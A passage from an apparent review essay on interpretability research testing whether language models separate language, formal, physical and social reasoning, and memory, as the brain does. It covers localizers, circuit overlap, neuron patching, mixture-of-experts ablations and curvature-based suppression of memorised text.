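However, the localizer is less likely to select outliers than Hanna and colleagues suggest. They argue that units with large activations tend to show large differences between conditions. But AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's t, which divides the difference by how much the unit's activation varies, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t unchanged. An outlier would be selected only if it reliably distinguished sentences from non-words, which some outliers may do.

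Other localizers also give some reason to doubt the objection. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same statistic to find units for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind, then set those units to zero. Removing the reasoning units did no more damage than removing random units in seven of ten models, and the same was true of the theory-of-mind units in six of ten. Jamaa and colleagues found similar results in a larger set of models. If the statistic usually selected outliers, all of these models should have broken down.

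Kryvosheieva and colleagues designed their random-label control partly to check for outliers. A unit selected because its activations are large or erratic should still be selected when the labels are random, but the overlap fell to about chance. Replacing the selected units' activations with their averages also did more damage than doing the same to random units, even though this would leave an outlier close to its usual size. However, their units distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so the same may not hold for units that distinguish sentences from non-words. Repeating the original ablation with averages instead of zeros would be a simple way to test this.

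### Ten tasks, five models

Hanna and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for circuits with minimal pairs and activation patching. They chose five formal and five functional tasks:

| Formal | Functional |
|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Work out who received an object |
| Choose "she" or "he" to match a noun | Track which object is in which box |
| Choose "never" where grammar rules out "ever" | Give the colour of one object in a list |
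| Name a category (roses are flowers) | Give a plausible end year for a war that began in 1842 |
| Form the plural or singular of an invented noun | Name a country's capital |

The researchers tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo), using 500 examples per task and the 85 percent threshold for faithfulness. If models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the functional ones.

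Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, with a median intersection over union (IoU) of 0.11. But the median IoU between formal circuits was only 0.15, and between functional circuits it was 0.11. If the circuits were equal in size, two formal tasks would share about 26 percent of their connections, and a formal and a functional task about 20 percent. The formal circuits are therefore far from being a single network that handles all of grammar and word meaning.

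The highest overlaps were between tasks that involve similar operations. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43. The three tasks about receiving objects, boxes and colours, which all require tracking a situation, averaged 0.27. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by their pattern of overlap, the tasks on agreement, "never" and invented nouns clustered together, but their nearest neighbour was the task about years. The task of naming categories clustered with the tasks about boxes and colours.

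Hanna and colleagues found that the functional circuits did not simply contain the circuits for grammar, even though all the functional tasks were in words. Such containment could have explained what little overlap there was between formal and functional circuits. Instead, large circuits contained much of the small ones, whether they were formal or functional. The researchers also gave Llama sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating a random token. Neither task involves sentences, but their circuits had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

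Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call these blocks a backbone and think they account for most of the overlap between circuits. But when they excluded the connections common to all the circuits, the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Why the two measures disagree

Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit works on another task, separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal and a functional task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks in one group, apart from the functional ones. The separation was even clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

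The two measures can disagree because a circuit needs complete routes from input to output. Suppose the circuits for tasks A and B have 100 connections each and share 20, for an IoU of 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 form the main route by which A's answer reaches the output, B's circuit will do A well. If they are scattered over many routes, corrupted activations will enter each route through the missing connections, and B's circuit may fail at A completely. Even with 95 shared connections and an IoU of 0.90, B's circuit could fail at A if the five missing connections were the only ones that led to the output.

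Faithfulness is also a biased measure, because a circuit scores higher if it leaves out connections that make the right answer less likely.

Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of whether two tasks share a mechanism. They compare it to experiments in which people do two tasks at once, where interference between the tasks suggests that they use the same resources. In the journal version of their paper, they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them.

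That conclusion fits the results, but the sharing is limited. A typical formal circuit restores only about 11 percent of the model's performance on another formal task. The functional tasks are also simple, such as recalling that Paris is the capital of France, and they cover only a very small part of thought. None of them tests social reasoning, which Hanna and colleagues left out because models of this size were generally poor at it.

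### Grammar in smaller pieces

If formal tasks share so little, grammar itself may consist of several mechanisms. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that no model used any single unit for all of them. The most general unit, in a Gemma model, was among the top 1 percent of units for 52 of the phenomena.

Agreement was the main exception. English has agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these keys", not "this keys"), and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the girl hurt herself"). Each of these types shared 15 to 23 percent of its units with the other types, but only 6 to 8 percent with phenomena that don't involve agreement. By chance they would share 1 percent. Within some other traditional categories, such as quantifiers, the different tests shared hardly any units.

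Some of the units shared by different types of agreement may be responding to unexpected words. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs so that only the meaning of a sentence changed, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, not far below the lowest overlap between two types of agreement. However, a multilingual model used some of the same units for agreement in different languages, and shared more of them when the languages had similar grammar, which counts against this explanation. English and Russian shared about 10 percent, and English and Chinese about 2 percent. These overlap figures don't show whether ablating the shared units would impair every type of agreement.

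### The same sum in digits and in words

Language and arithmetic tasks usually differ in vocabulary as well as in the ability they test, so a circuit for sums might be distinct from a circuit for grammar only because one handles digits and the other handles words. To separate the effects of vocabulary and ability, Kisako and colleagues used the same arithmetic expressions in several tasks. In one, the model calculates 2 * 1 + 3 and answers in digits. In another, it reads "two times one plus three" and answers "five". In a third, it reads the expression in digits and only spells it out in words.

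They also tested agreement, pronouns and categories. These are the cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, one of their five models, using circuits with the top 2.5 percent of connections. Each row is a circuit and each column is a task they tried it on:

| Circuit found for | Calculation, digits | Calculation, words | Spelling out | Agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
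| Calculation, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Calculation, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The task mattered more than whether the expression was written in digits or words. On calculations written in words, the circuit found for digits scored 0.53, close to the 0.57 scored by the circuit found for that version. When the model had to spell out the expression instead of calculating, the digit circuit scored only 0.40, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found for that task.

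Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic are largely separate. The table gives much stronger evidence that calculation circuits don't handle language than that language circuits don't handle calculation. The calculation circuits scored near zero on the three language tasks (−0.01 to 0.07). But the agreement circuit scored 0.24 on calculation, 40 percent of what calculation's own circuit scored, and the category circuit did better on calculation than on agreement or pronouns.

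One possible reason is the choice of pairs. An agreement pair differs only in its subject, but in a calculation pair the whole expression changes, for instance from 2 * 12 + 3 to 13 − 4 + 9. Any circuit that passes on some of the numbers might therefore recover part of the answer. If so, the 0.24 is weak evidence about grammar, and random circuits of the same size should score about as well. The pattern also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, the three language circuits scored no more than 0.09 on calculation, while the calculation circuit scored 0.41.

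### Nested structure in sentences and sums

Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have parts nested inside other parts, so some linguists expect them to share a mechanism. To test this, Kisako and colleagues asked models which term to calculate first in expressions such as 6 + 2 * 5. They also asked for the head word of the smallest phrase in short sentences. In "many students study", the smallest phrase is "many students" and the answer is "students". In "students often study", the phrase is "often study" and the answer is "study".

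In Qwen3-8B, neither circuit worked well on the other's task. The circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit. The circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. The 0.18 is especially low, since every other circuit scored at least 0.30 on expressions, including the ones for agreement and pronouns. But those scores were probably inflated, because Kisako and colleagues marked only the first token of the answer ("2" rather than "2 * 5"). Most of the language circuits scored lower when the whole answer was marked.

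This may not be evidence of a boundary between language and arithmetic, because the model may not work out the structure of a sum at all. The circuit for finding the first term scored only 0.24 on calculation itself, but a model that calculated step by step should depend heavily on that circuit, because it would have to know which operation comes first. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models instead handle several terms at once, perhaps using memorised results and rules of thumb.

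The sentence task didn't belong with the other language tasks either. Its circuit scored −0.03 on agreement but 0.47 on spelling out a sum. Answering a question about a sentence's grammar seems to use different parts of the model from producing a grammatical sentence, though most people would count both as language. Having to pick an item out of the prompt might explain some of the similarity to spelling out, but not all of it, because finding the first term in an expression also requires this and its circuit scored only 0.05 on spelling out.

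### Naming errors in models and patients

Another way to compare models with people is to look at the mistakes each makes after damage, as *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) does. On a widely held view, people name a picture by first choosing a word for its meaning and then assembling the word's sounds. A patient who calls a cat a "dog" has probably gone wrong at the first step, and one who says "mat" at the second. The paper's comparison relies on the fact that a model that produces written tokens never assembles sounds. Damaging the model should therefore reproduce the pattern of patients' errors in meaning but not their errors in sound.

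Yang and colleagues added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images, and compared its answers on 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. For six of eight types of response, including correct answers, the model and the patients tended to give that response to the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. For real words that sound like the right one, and for invented words that don't, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.08. The team had predicted no match for these two types, and had made no firm prediction for two of the six that did match.

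The result supports the view that people choose words and assemble sounds in separate stages. It is weaker evidence about how models are organised, because the noise wasn't aimed at parts selected for language.

Damaged models also differ from patients in how often symptoms occur and how they combine. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero in five small models and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in some of the models' text, but the rates differed from those in patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4 percent of the models' responses and 10.9 percent of the human samples, while difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3 percent of the models' responses and 22.2 percent of the human samples. In a smaller set of texts scored by clinicians, 50 of 306 human samples matched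 a classic aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model samples.

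## Are formal, physical and social reasoning separate?

Neuroscientists divide thought itself into several systems. In people, the multiple demand network, which spans parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code. Other networks respond when people predict how objects will behave, or when they work out what somebody believes or wants. Han and colleagues tested whether language models have similar divisions. They collected 46 tasks and assigned each one to a domain according to the network it should engage in a person:

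| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" needs "stand", and "The actress" needs "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 (9 arithmetic, 4 logic, 7 code and algorithms) | 666 / 18 is 37, and 486 / 18 is 27 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck floats, and a heavy iron chain sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Someone praised in front of the class feels proud, and someone shamed there feels ashamed |

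The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Their accuracy averaged 81 to 85 percent in every domain, so no domain was much harder than the others. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to choose the top 0.1 percent of MLP neurons, then patched those neurons while the model did the other tasks.

### Results for each domain

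The intersection over union (IoU) averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains, and accuracy fell by 25.9 and 2.5 points respectively. These averages conceal large differences between the domains:

| Domain | IoU within the domain (%) | IoU with other domains (%) | Drop in its own domain | Drop in other domains | Drop caused by other domains' neurons |
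|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

All six models showed the overall pattern, and the pairs of tasks that shared the most neurons were largely the same across models. Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the tasks by neuron overlap, without information about the domains. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, the researchers had set the number of groups to four, so this result doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

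In one example, the researchers asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5 percent of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they did the same to the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions.

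### How strong is the separation?

The average drop of 25.9 points within domains mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the drop would be about 19 points within domains and 2.4 points across them. That difference is still large, but the averages hide how weak the effect is for social reasoning.

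Patching the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points. This was four times the drop on non-social tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Patching other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, which was not significantly different from 7.9 either (p = 0.146). Social tasks did share significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks. With only nine tasks, the test may have missed a real effect. It is also possible that recognising emotions, attributing beliefs and judging manners don't have much in common inside a model.

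The figures for other domains are also averages, so they could hide a strong link between two particular domains. In the extreme case, the neurons for physical tasks could cause all the damage that other domains' neurons do to social tasks. They would then lower social scores by about 15 points, almost twice as much as the neurons for other social tasks do. The clustering result makes this unlikely, but only separate figures for each pair of domains could rule it out.

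Even within a domain, two tasks share on average slightly less than a quarter of their top neurons, and two social tasks share only about 16 percent. Some of this sharing may come from tasks that are nearly the same. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks cover just four kinds of problem, each written once in symbols and once in words. About a third of the formal pairs match arithmetic with arithmetic, logic with logic or code with code. If those pairs had an IoU of 30 percent and the other formal pairs only 6 percent, the formal average would still be about 14 percent. Han and colleagues find that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning, so near-duplicate tasks don't explain all the sharing within the formal domain. But the domain may contain separable parts, since Kean and Boix-Adsera disrupted a model's judgement of conditional arguments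 while largely sparing its multiplication.

The choice of replacement value is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to switch off a kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tried replacing neurons' values in Qwen2.5-32B with averages instead of the values for the wrong answer. Doing this to the neurons for one physical task lowered scores on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points, and doing it to those for one social task lowered scores on other social tasks by only 1.9. Scores on tasks in other domains fell by 0.6 points in both cases. The differences were statistically reliable, but a model that loses less than two points can still reason about objects and people. The model hardly depends on these neurons to find the right answer, even though they can evidently push it towards a wrong one. Other neurons may carry the same information, or may compensate when it is lost.

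### What else could the neurons have in common?

Neurons that matter for several physical tasks may not represent anything physical. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format, which gives two solved examples and then a new case. The model has to match the new case to the example it resembles and repeat that example's label, such as "floats" or "absorbs". Neurons that help with this matching would count as shared physical reasoning neurons. Three of the social tasks also use two solved examples, which may be one reason physical tasks overlap more with other domains than formal or language tasks do.

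In the other two physical tasks, the two versions in each pair involve the same objects but ask different questions. For example, one asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the other asks which is harder. A neuron that represents how well bricks stack will have much the same activity in both versions, so the search will miss it. The search will find neurons that respond differently to "easier" and "harder" and pass that difference on to the answer. Three of the four logic tasks are similar, with one version asking which conclusion is right and the other asking which is wrong.

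Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They would miss a neuron that computes who saw what while the model processes the story but has no direct role at the last token. They did not score attention heads either. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that two quite different tasks shared most of their important heads, so the domains could share far more than the MLP neuron results suggest.

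The comparison with the brain is looser than the four-way table implies. Han and colleagues note that many of these tasks have not been tested directly in human brains, and that they assigned tasks to brain networks based on what each network is generally thought to do. The human multiple demand network also responds to tasks that have little to do with formal reasoning, such as memory tests. A counterpart in a model should therefore matter for hard tasks in general. Neurons that mattered only for arithmetic, logic and code would reflect a different kind of division, even if it were just as sharp.

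### Two checks on the method

The first check repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but hardly any of the others. It got both halves of a pair right 77 percent of the time for language, 3 percent for formal reasoning, 5 percent for physical reasoning and 9 percent for social reasoning. Its within-domain overlap was 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. The prompts and method therefore don't produce the three reasoning domains in every model.

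That result is less informative about the shared prompts. GPT-2 usually ranks the same answer higher for both halves of a pair, so there is little difference for attribution patching to trace. A model too weak to use two solved examples might also lack neurons for matching a new case to them. A large model could have such neurons and use them on every task with that format, whatever the subject.

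In a second check, Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could explain the groups. Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, such as words for people and feelings in one domain and for materials and liquids in another. The researchers clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The adjusted Rand index was 0.12 with simple word counts, 0.36 with a standard set of word embeddings, 0.39 with a model that represents whole sentences, and 0.04 with the embeddings that Qwen2.5-32B uses for input tokens. All four scores were well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap.

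They then estimated how much more two tasks overlapped if they belonged to the same domain, after controlling for the similarity of their prompts. The estimate was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures of similarity but only 0.14 with the sentence model, and all four estimates were significant. So shared vocabulary can't account for the result, but similarity of meaning might account for a good part of it. The middle layers of a model with tens of billions of parameters probably represent a prompt's subject in more detail than a small sentence model does, and controlling for that might shrink the remaining effect further.

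A more direct test would combine the subject of one domain with the reasoning of another. For example, "Ali had two friends and made three more. How many friends does he have now?" is about people but requires addition. If patching the neurons for emotion tasks disrupted the answer, those neurons would be responding to the subject. If patching the neurons for bare sums disrupted it, the division between neurons would follow the type of computation. Two of the logic tasks already use sentences about chefs, writers or farmers, so it would be useful to know how much their neurons overlap with those for the social tasks.

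### Looking for social reasoning with localizers

Jamaa and colleagues used localizers for theory of mind and mathematics and found no separation between the two. Removing the mathematics units impaired theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least responsive units did significantly more harm than removing either the most responsive units or random ones.

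That last result may come from the contrast between hard and easy sums. A unit needed for every sum might respond equally to both, and so rank near the bottom. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the stimuli, and looking at activity inside each layer as well as at its output.

Their theory-of-mind localizer might also have missed social units. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) trained models in which one known part specialises in social reasoning. A theory-of-mind localizer with the same number of stories was not very good at picking out that part, although it did better in the larger model. So when such a localizer finds no social module in an ordinary model, that is weak evidence that the model has none. A similar miss is less likely for mathematics, because the localizer for demanding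 reasoning did pick out the part that specialises in logic.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used much larger localizers to test whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items in the style of materials that had been used to locate the theory-of-mind network in people. Some were false-belief stories, in which, for example, Mia moves Tom's keys from a bowl to a drawer while he is out. Another set used the same story about dividing money in both conditions and changed only the question, which was either what a player believed or how much money he would have.

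Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind and pragmatics correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. To test directly for shared mechanisms, Tsvilodub and colleagues ablated the localized units in 20 models. In their regression, the ablation lowered theory of mind by 0.25 and pragmatics by 0.30, but ablating the least responsive units caused most of this drop too. Ablating the selected units lowered theory of mind by only 0.06 more and pragmatics by only 0.07 more, though both differences were statistically credible. If these numbers are log-odds, as is usual in this kind of regression, a model with 70 percent accuracy on theory of mind would lose between 5 and 6 percentage points, of which little more than 1 would be specific to the selected units.

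Only the localizers based on beliefs and on money games produced this extra damage. The one built from ironic and deceptive remarks is the closest to pragmatics but did not, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. They also could not show that the ablations hurt pragmatics more than general language ability. They call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive, which seems right.

They also tested whether the ablations affected analogies and entity tracking in 13 of the models, which is more revealing. Entity tracking here meant reading what is in each of several boxes, then saying what one of them contains. With most of the localizers, entity tracking suffered at least as much as theory of mind and pragmatics, while analogies suffered less or showed a different pattern. To say where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to track where they were and where they went, as well as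 what Tom knows. So the localizer may have found units that social reasoning uses to keep track of a situation, but that aren't themselves social. Hanna and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their circuits for tasks about objects changing hands, boxes and colours overlapped more than most others.

### Can these results all be true?

Model size doesn't explain why Han and colleagues found separation and Jamaa and colleagues didn't. The models Jamaa and colleagues tested included four of the six that Han and colleagues used, among them the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no credible difference in how much their ablations damaged small and large models.

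The method of selection is a better explanation. Unlike a localizer, attribution patching takes into account whether a unit's response affects the answer. The tests also differ. Han and colleagues patched in misleading values and measured the effect on short minimal pairs that the model had already got right. Jamaa and colleagues zeroed ten times as large a share of the units they considered and asked the model to write its answers to ordinary benchmark questions, which may need several abilities at once. If this ablation disrupted the model in general, it could hide a small selective effect.

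The tasks differ as well. In one of Han and colleagues' social tasks, the model reads in two short sentences that Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside. It then has to say whether he believes that the candle is in the bakery. Jamaa and colleagues used theory-of-mind benchmarks with longer stories or conversations in which one character misses a change that others know about. A model could have separate neurons for judging that praise makes people proud and still rely on general situation tracking for a false-belief story. The results would then conflict only if all social reasoning had to use a single mechanism.

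The gap between this research and the circuit work on language depends partly on how many parts one counts. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, formal linguistic tasks overlapped only about 1.4 times as much with one another as with other tasks. For Han and colleagues' domains, the ratio was 4.3 among the top 0.1 percent of neurons, but it was also 1.4 among the top 5 percent (14.1 percent overlap within domains and 10.2 percent across them). The match may be a coincidence, because Hanna and colleagues counted connections rather than neurons. But the match would make sense if the most influential neurons were specialised and much of the rest were shared. A circuit has to include everything needed to get from the prompt to the answer, so it will contain many of the shared parts.

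Han and colleagues also used larger models than Hanna and colleagues did, and their language tasks were more alike, with three of the eight testing whether a determiner agrees with its noun. They divided reasoning into three domains, whereas Hanna and colleagues put all functional tasks in one group. If physical and social reasoning are separate, combining them will make the functional tasks appear to have little in common.

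### Why might separation arise?

Some neuroscientists think that brains are specialised partly to save energy. The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy, and reserving different neurons for different tasks is one way to reduce this, because fewer neurons are active at a time. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, whether a neuron's activity is high or low, and its training doesn't penalise high activity. If models still become specialised, saving energy can't be the only possible cause of specialisation.

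Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes this separation. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model might need to infer a motive, check whether a bullet could have come through the window and rule out suspects by logic. If the same neurons carried all this information at once, the signals could become confused. Learning creates a similar problem. If one weight affects both the answer to a sum and the answer to a question about someone's feelings, an update that corrects the first answer may spoil the second. Separate neurons would prevent this.

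Some support for this comes from simpler networks. Han and colleagues cite a vision network trained to recognise both faces and objects, which developed a separate subnetwork for each without being instructed to. But none of the experiments on language models varied the amount of interference to see whether specialisation followed. The division could also come from the training text. Code, physics textbooks and novels differ in vocabulary and format as well as in the reasoning they require, so a model that first learned to tell these texts apart might develop separate neurons for each kind of reasoning simply because each appears in a different kind of text.

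Han and colleagues compare models and brains to unrelated species that evolve the same trait, as bats and whales both evolved echolocation. But language models learn from text that people wrote, which weakens the comparison. Models could learn a human way of dividing up the world from that text, even if it were not the best solution for every intelligent system.

But a network also benefits from reusing parameters across tasks, because it has a limited number of them. A model might therefore separate computations that would disrupt each other and share those that several tasks need. This would produce partly separate domains that share operations such as addition or situation tracking, which is roughly what the experiments have found.

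### Models with built-in divisions

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers divide models this way mainly for efficiency. They don't assign experts to particular faculties, and training determines what each expert does. If reasoning naturally fell into separate parts, we might find an expert, or a group of experts, for each kind of reasoning.

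Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts act as separate modules in Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Before removing any experts, they registered six groups of 16 that the router favoured for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. A group counted as a module if removing it harmed its own subject more than removing random experts did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much as its own. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it cut the probability of the correct next token by an average factor of about six in Arabic text and about one and a half in English, the worst affected of the other languages.

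Whether the mathematics group appeared specialised depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage from removing it. When the model had to solve problems, its score fell by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they measured only the probability the model assigned to the correct solution, the damage looked much more selective, though not reliably. The accuracy tests were small, with only 25 mathematics problems, and no group represented physical or social reasoning. Still, mathematics and general reasoning may need some of the same computations, whereas Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can detect immediately.

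This doesn't contradict the results for individual neurons, because an expert contains many neurons and may do several unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that responds to words for injuries, to computer code and to the endings of brand names. Where experts specialise in reasoning, they may divide it by step instead of by subject. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) found that the experts associated with behaviours such as planning were partly the same across five subject areas. Removing experts one at a time may also reveal little. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) found that removing a single expert that the model used for a subject didn't reliably harm performance on that subject more than on others, possibly because other experts compensated.

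*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* takes the opposite approach and assigns the experts their roles. AlKhamissi and colleagues started with five small models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer to serve as experts. These were meant to handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each modelled on a network in the brain. The team then collected 3,055 worked solutions to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o label each sentence with the expert that should handle it. They trained the experts on these sentences, then trained a router to choose among the experts. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without these labels.

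The small amount of labelled data was enough to establish a division that largely survived the rest of the training. Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved scores on them. Removing the language expert harmed performance on every benchmark, as expected if the model needs it to read the questions. The division was less clear in broader tests, where some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. The model had no expert for physical reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether physical reasoning would separate equally well.

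These models also indirectly test the interference explanation. If different kinds of reasoning seriously disrupted one another, giving each its own expert should improve performance. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* compares its models with undivided models and with models whose experts had no assigned roles, all trained on the same data. The specialised models did as well or better on reasoning benchmarks, which is mild support at most for the interference explanation. Interference should also be worst in small models, which have little spare capacity, so separate experts could help even less in a large model.

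## Are memory and reasoning separate?

None of Han and colleagues' four domains is memory, so their experiments leave open whether a model that answers 43 to "What is 17 + 26?" is remembering or reasoning. Part of the difficulty is that people use "memory" for at least three different things in a language model:

| What the model does | Where the information is | Closest human memory |
|---|---|---|
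| Recites a passage from its training text word for word | Weights | Knowing a poem by heart |
| Answers a question using a fact it learned in training | Weights | General knowledge, which psychologists call semantic memory |
| Uses something from earlier in the prompt or its own output | Activations | Short-term or working memory |

### How far the human comparisons hold

People usually learn a poem by heart on purpose, but models also recite text that nobody would try to learn. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) includes examples such as a website's notice about which HTML tags its comments may contain.

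A language model may use different parts to recall the same fact when the question format changes, whereas the comparison with general knowledge suggests that it stores the fact once and can use it in any format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the neurons and attention heads a model uses to recall a fact in each format, such as an open question, a gap to fill or a multiple-choice list. For the official languages of countries, zeroing the parts found for one format cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 percent, but cut its accuracy on the same facts in other formats by at most 8 percent.

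The search favored sets of parts that didn't affect other formats, so it may have exaggerated the separation. But the model's training history gives independent evidence that the formats are separate. Elhelo and colleagues looked at cases where a model could already recall a fact in one format and was competent at a second format. In 47.9 percent of them, it still couldn't give that fact in the second format. Human recall also depends on how the question relates to the way the person learned the answer, so the difference between people and models is partly one of degree.

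The closest match for working memory is the information in the context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). As a model reads, it stores some of its activations for each token so that attention heads can use them later. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, classes this store as short-term memory and changes to the weights as closer to long-term memory. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction. A model with fixed weights resembles H.M. in that it can use what it has just read but keeps nothing for the next conversation unless something outside the model saves the text.

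*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compared models with people on the N-back task, which asks whether each item in a series matches the one N places earlier. Models, like people, do worse as N grows, and they often wrongly report a match when an item matches one at a neighbouring position. In 15 models, the attention heads used for the task usually attended to the right item even when the model missed a match. The failure came afterwards, when other items interfered. This fits one account of the limits of human working memory.

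H.M. could repeat six digits in order, while models can use facts from thousands of tokens earlier, so their capacities are very different. The limits in models may not reflect a single capacity either. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) measured how well models keep early information despite competing later information, and how well they pick out recent information despite competing earlier information. The two scores correlated at only 0.21, and larger models did better only at keeping early information.

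### Curvature and memorised text

Merullo and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, found a way to suppress recitation without first finding the parts responsible for any particular passage. (Merullo also co-wrote the earlier study of attention heads shared between the name and colour tasks.) Their method relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Suppose someone changes the weights slightly in one direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights. If training has settled at a low point, then for a small change of size ε,

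rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × ε²

A step of ε = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.25 in a direction where the curvature is 50, and by 0.005 where it is 1. Earlier researchers found that the loss on a single memorised item is sharply curved in some directions, so a small change to the weights in those directions is enough to spoil the exact wording.

Averaging over many texts reverses this pattern. If the model uses one direction for all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 on each, that direction's average curvature is 1. If another direction helps the model recite only one of those texts, with a curvature of 50 on that text and zero on the other 999, its average is 0.05. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the directions used for recitation to look flat on average, and the directions used for abilities shared across many texts to look more curved.

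Computing every curvature directly would require an entry for each pair of weights, which is impossible for a large model. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) estimates it for one weight matrix at a time. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations *a* entering each matrix and the gradients *g* of the loss at its output. The estimate is

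F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G is the average of ggᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ

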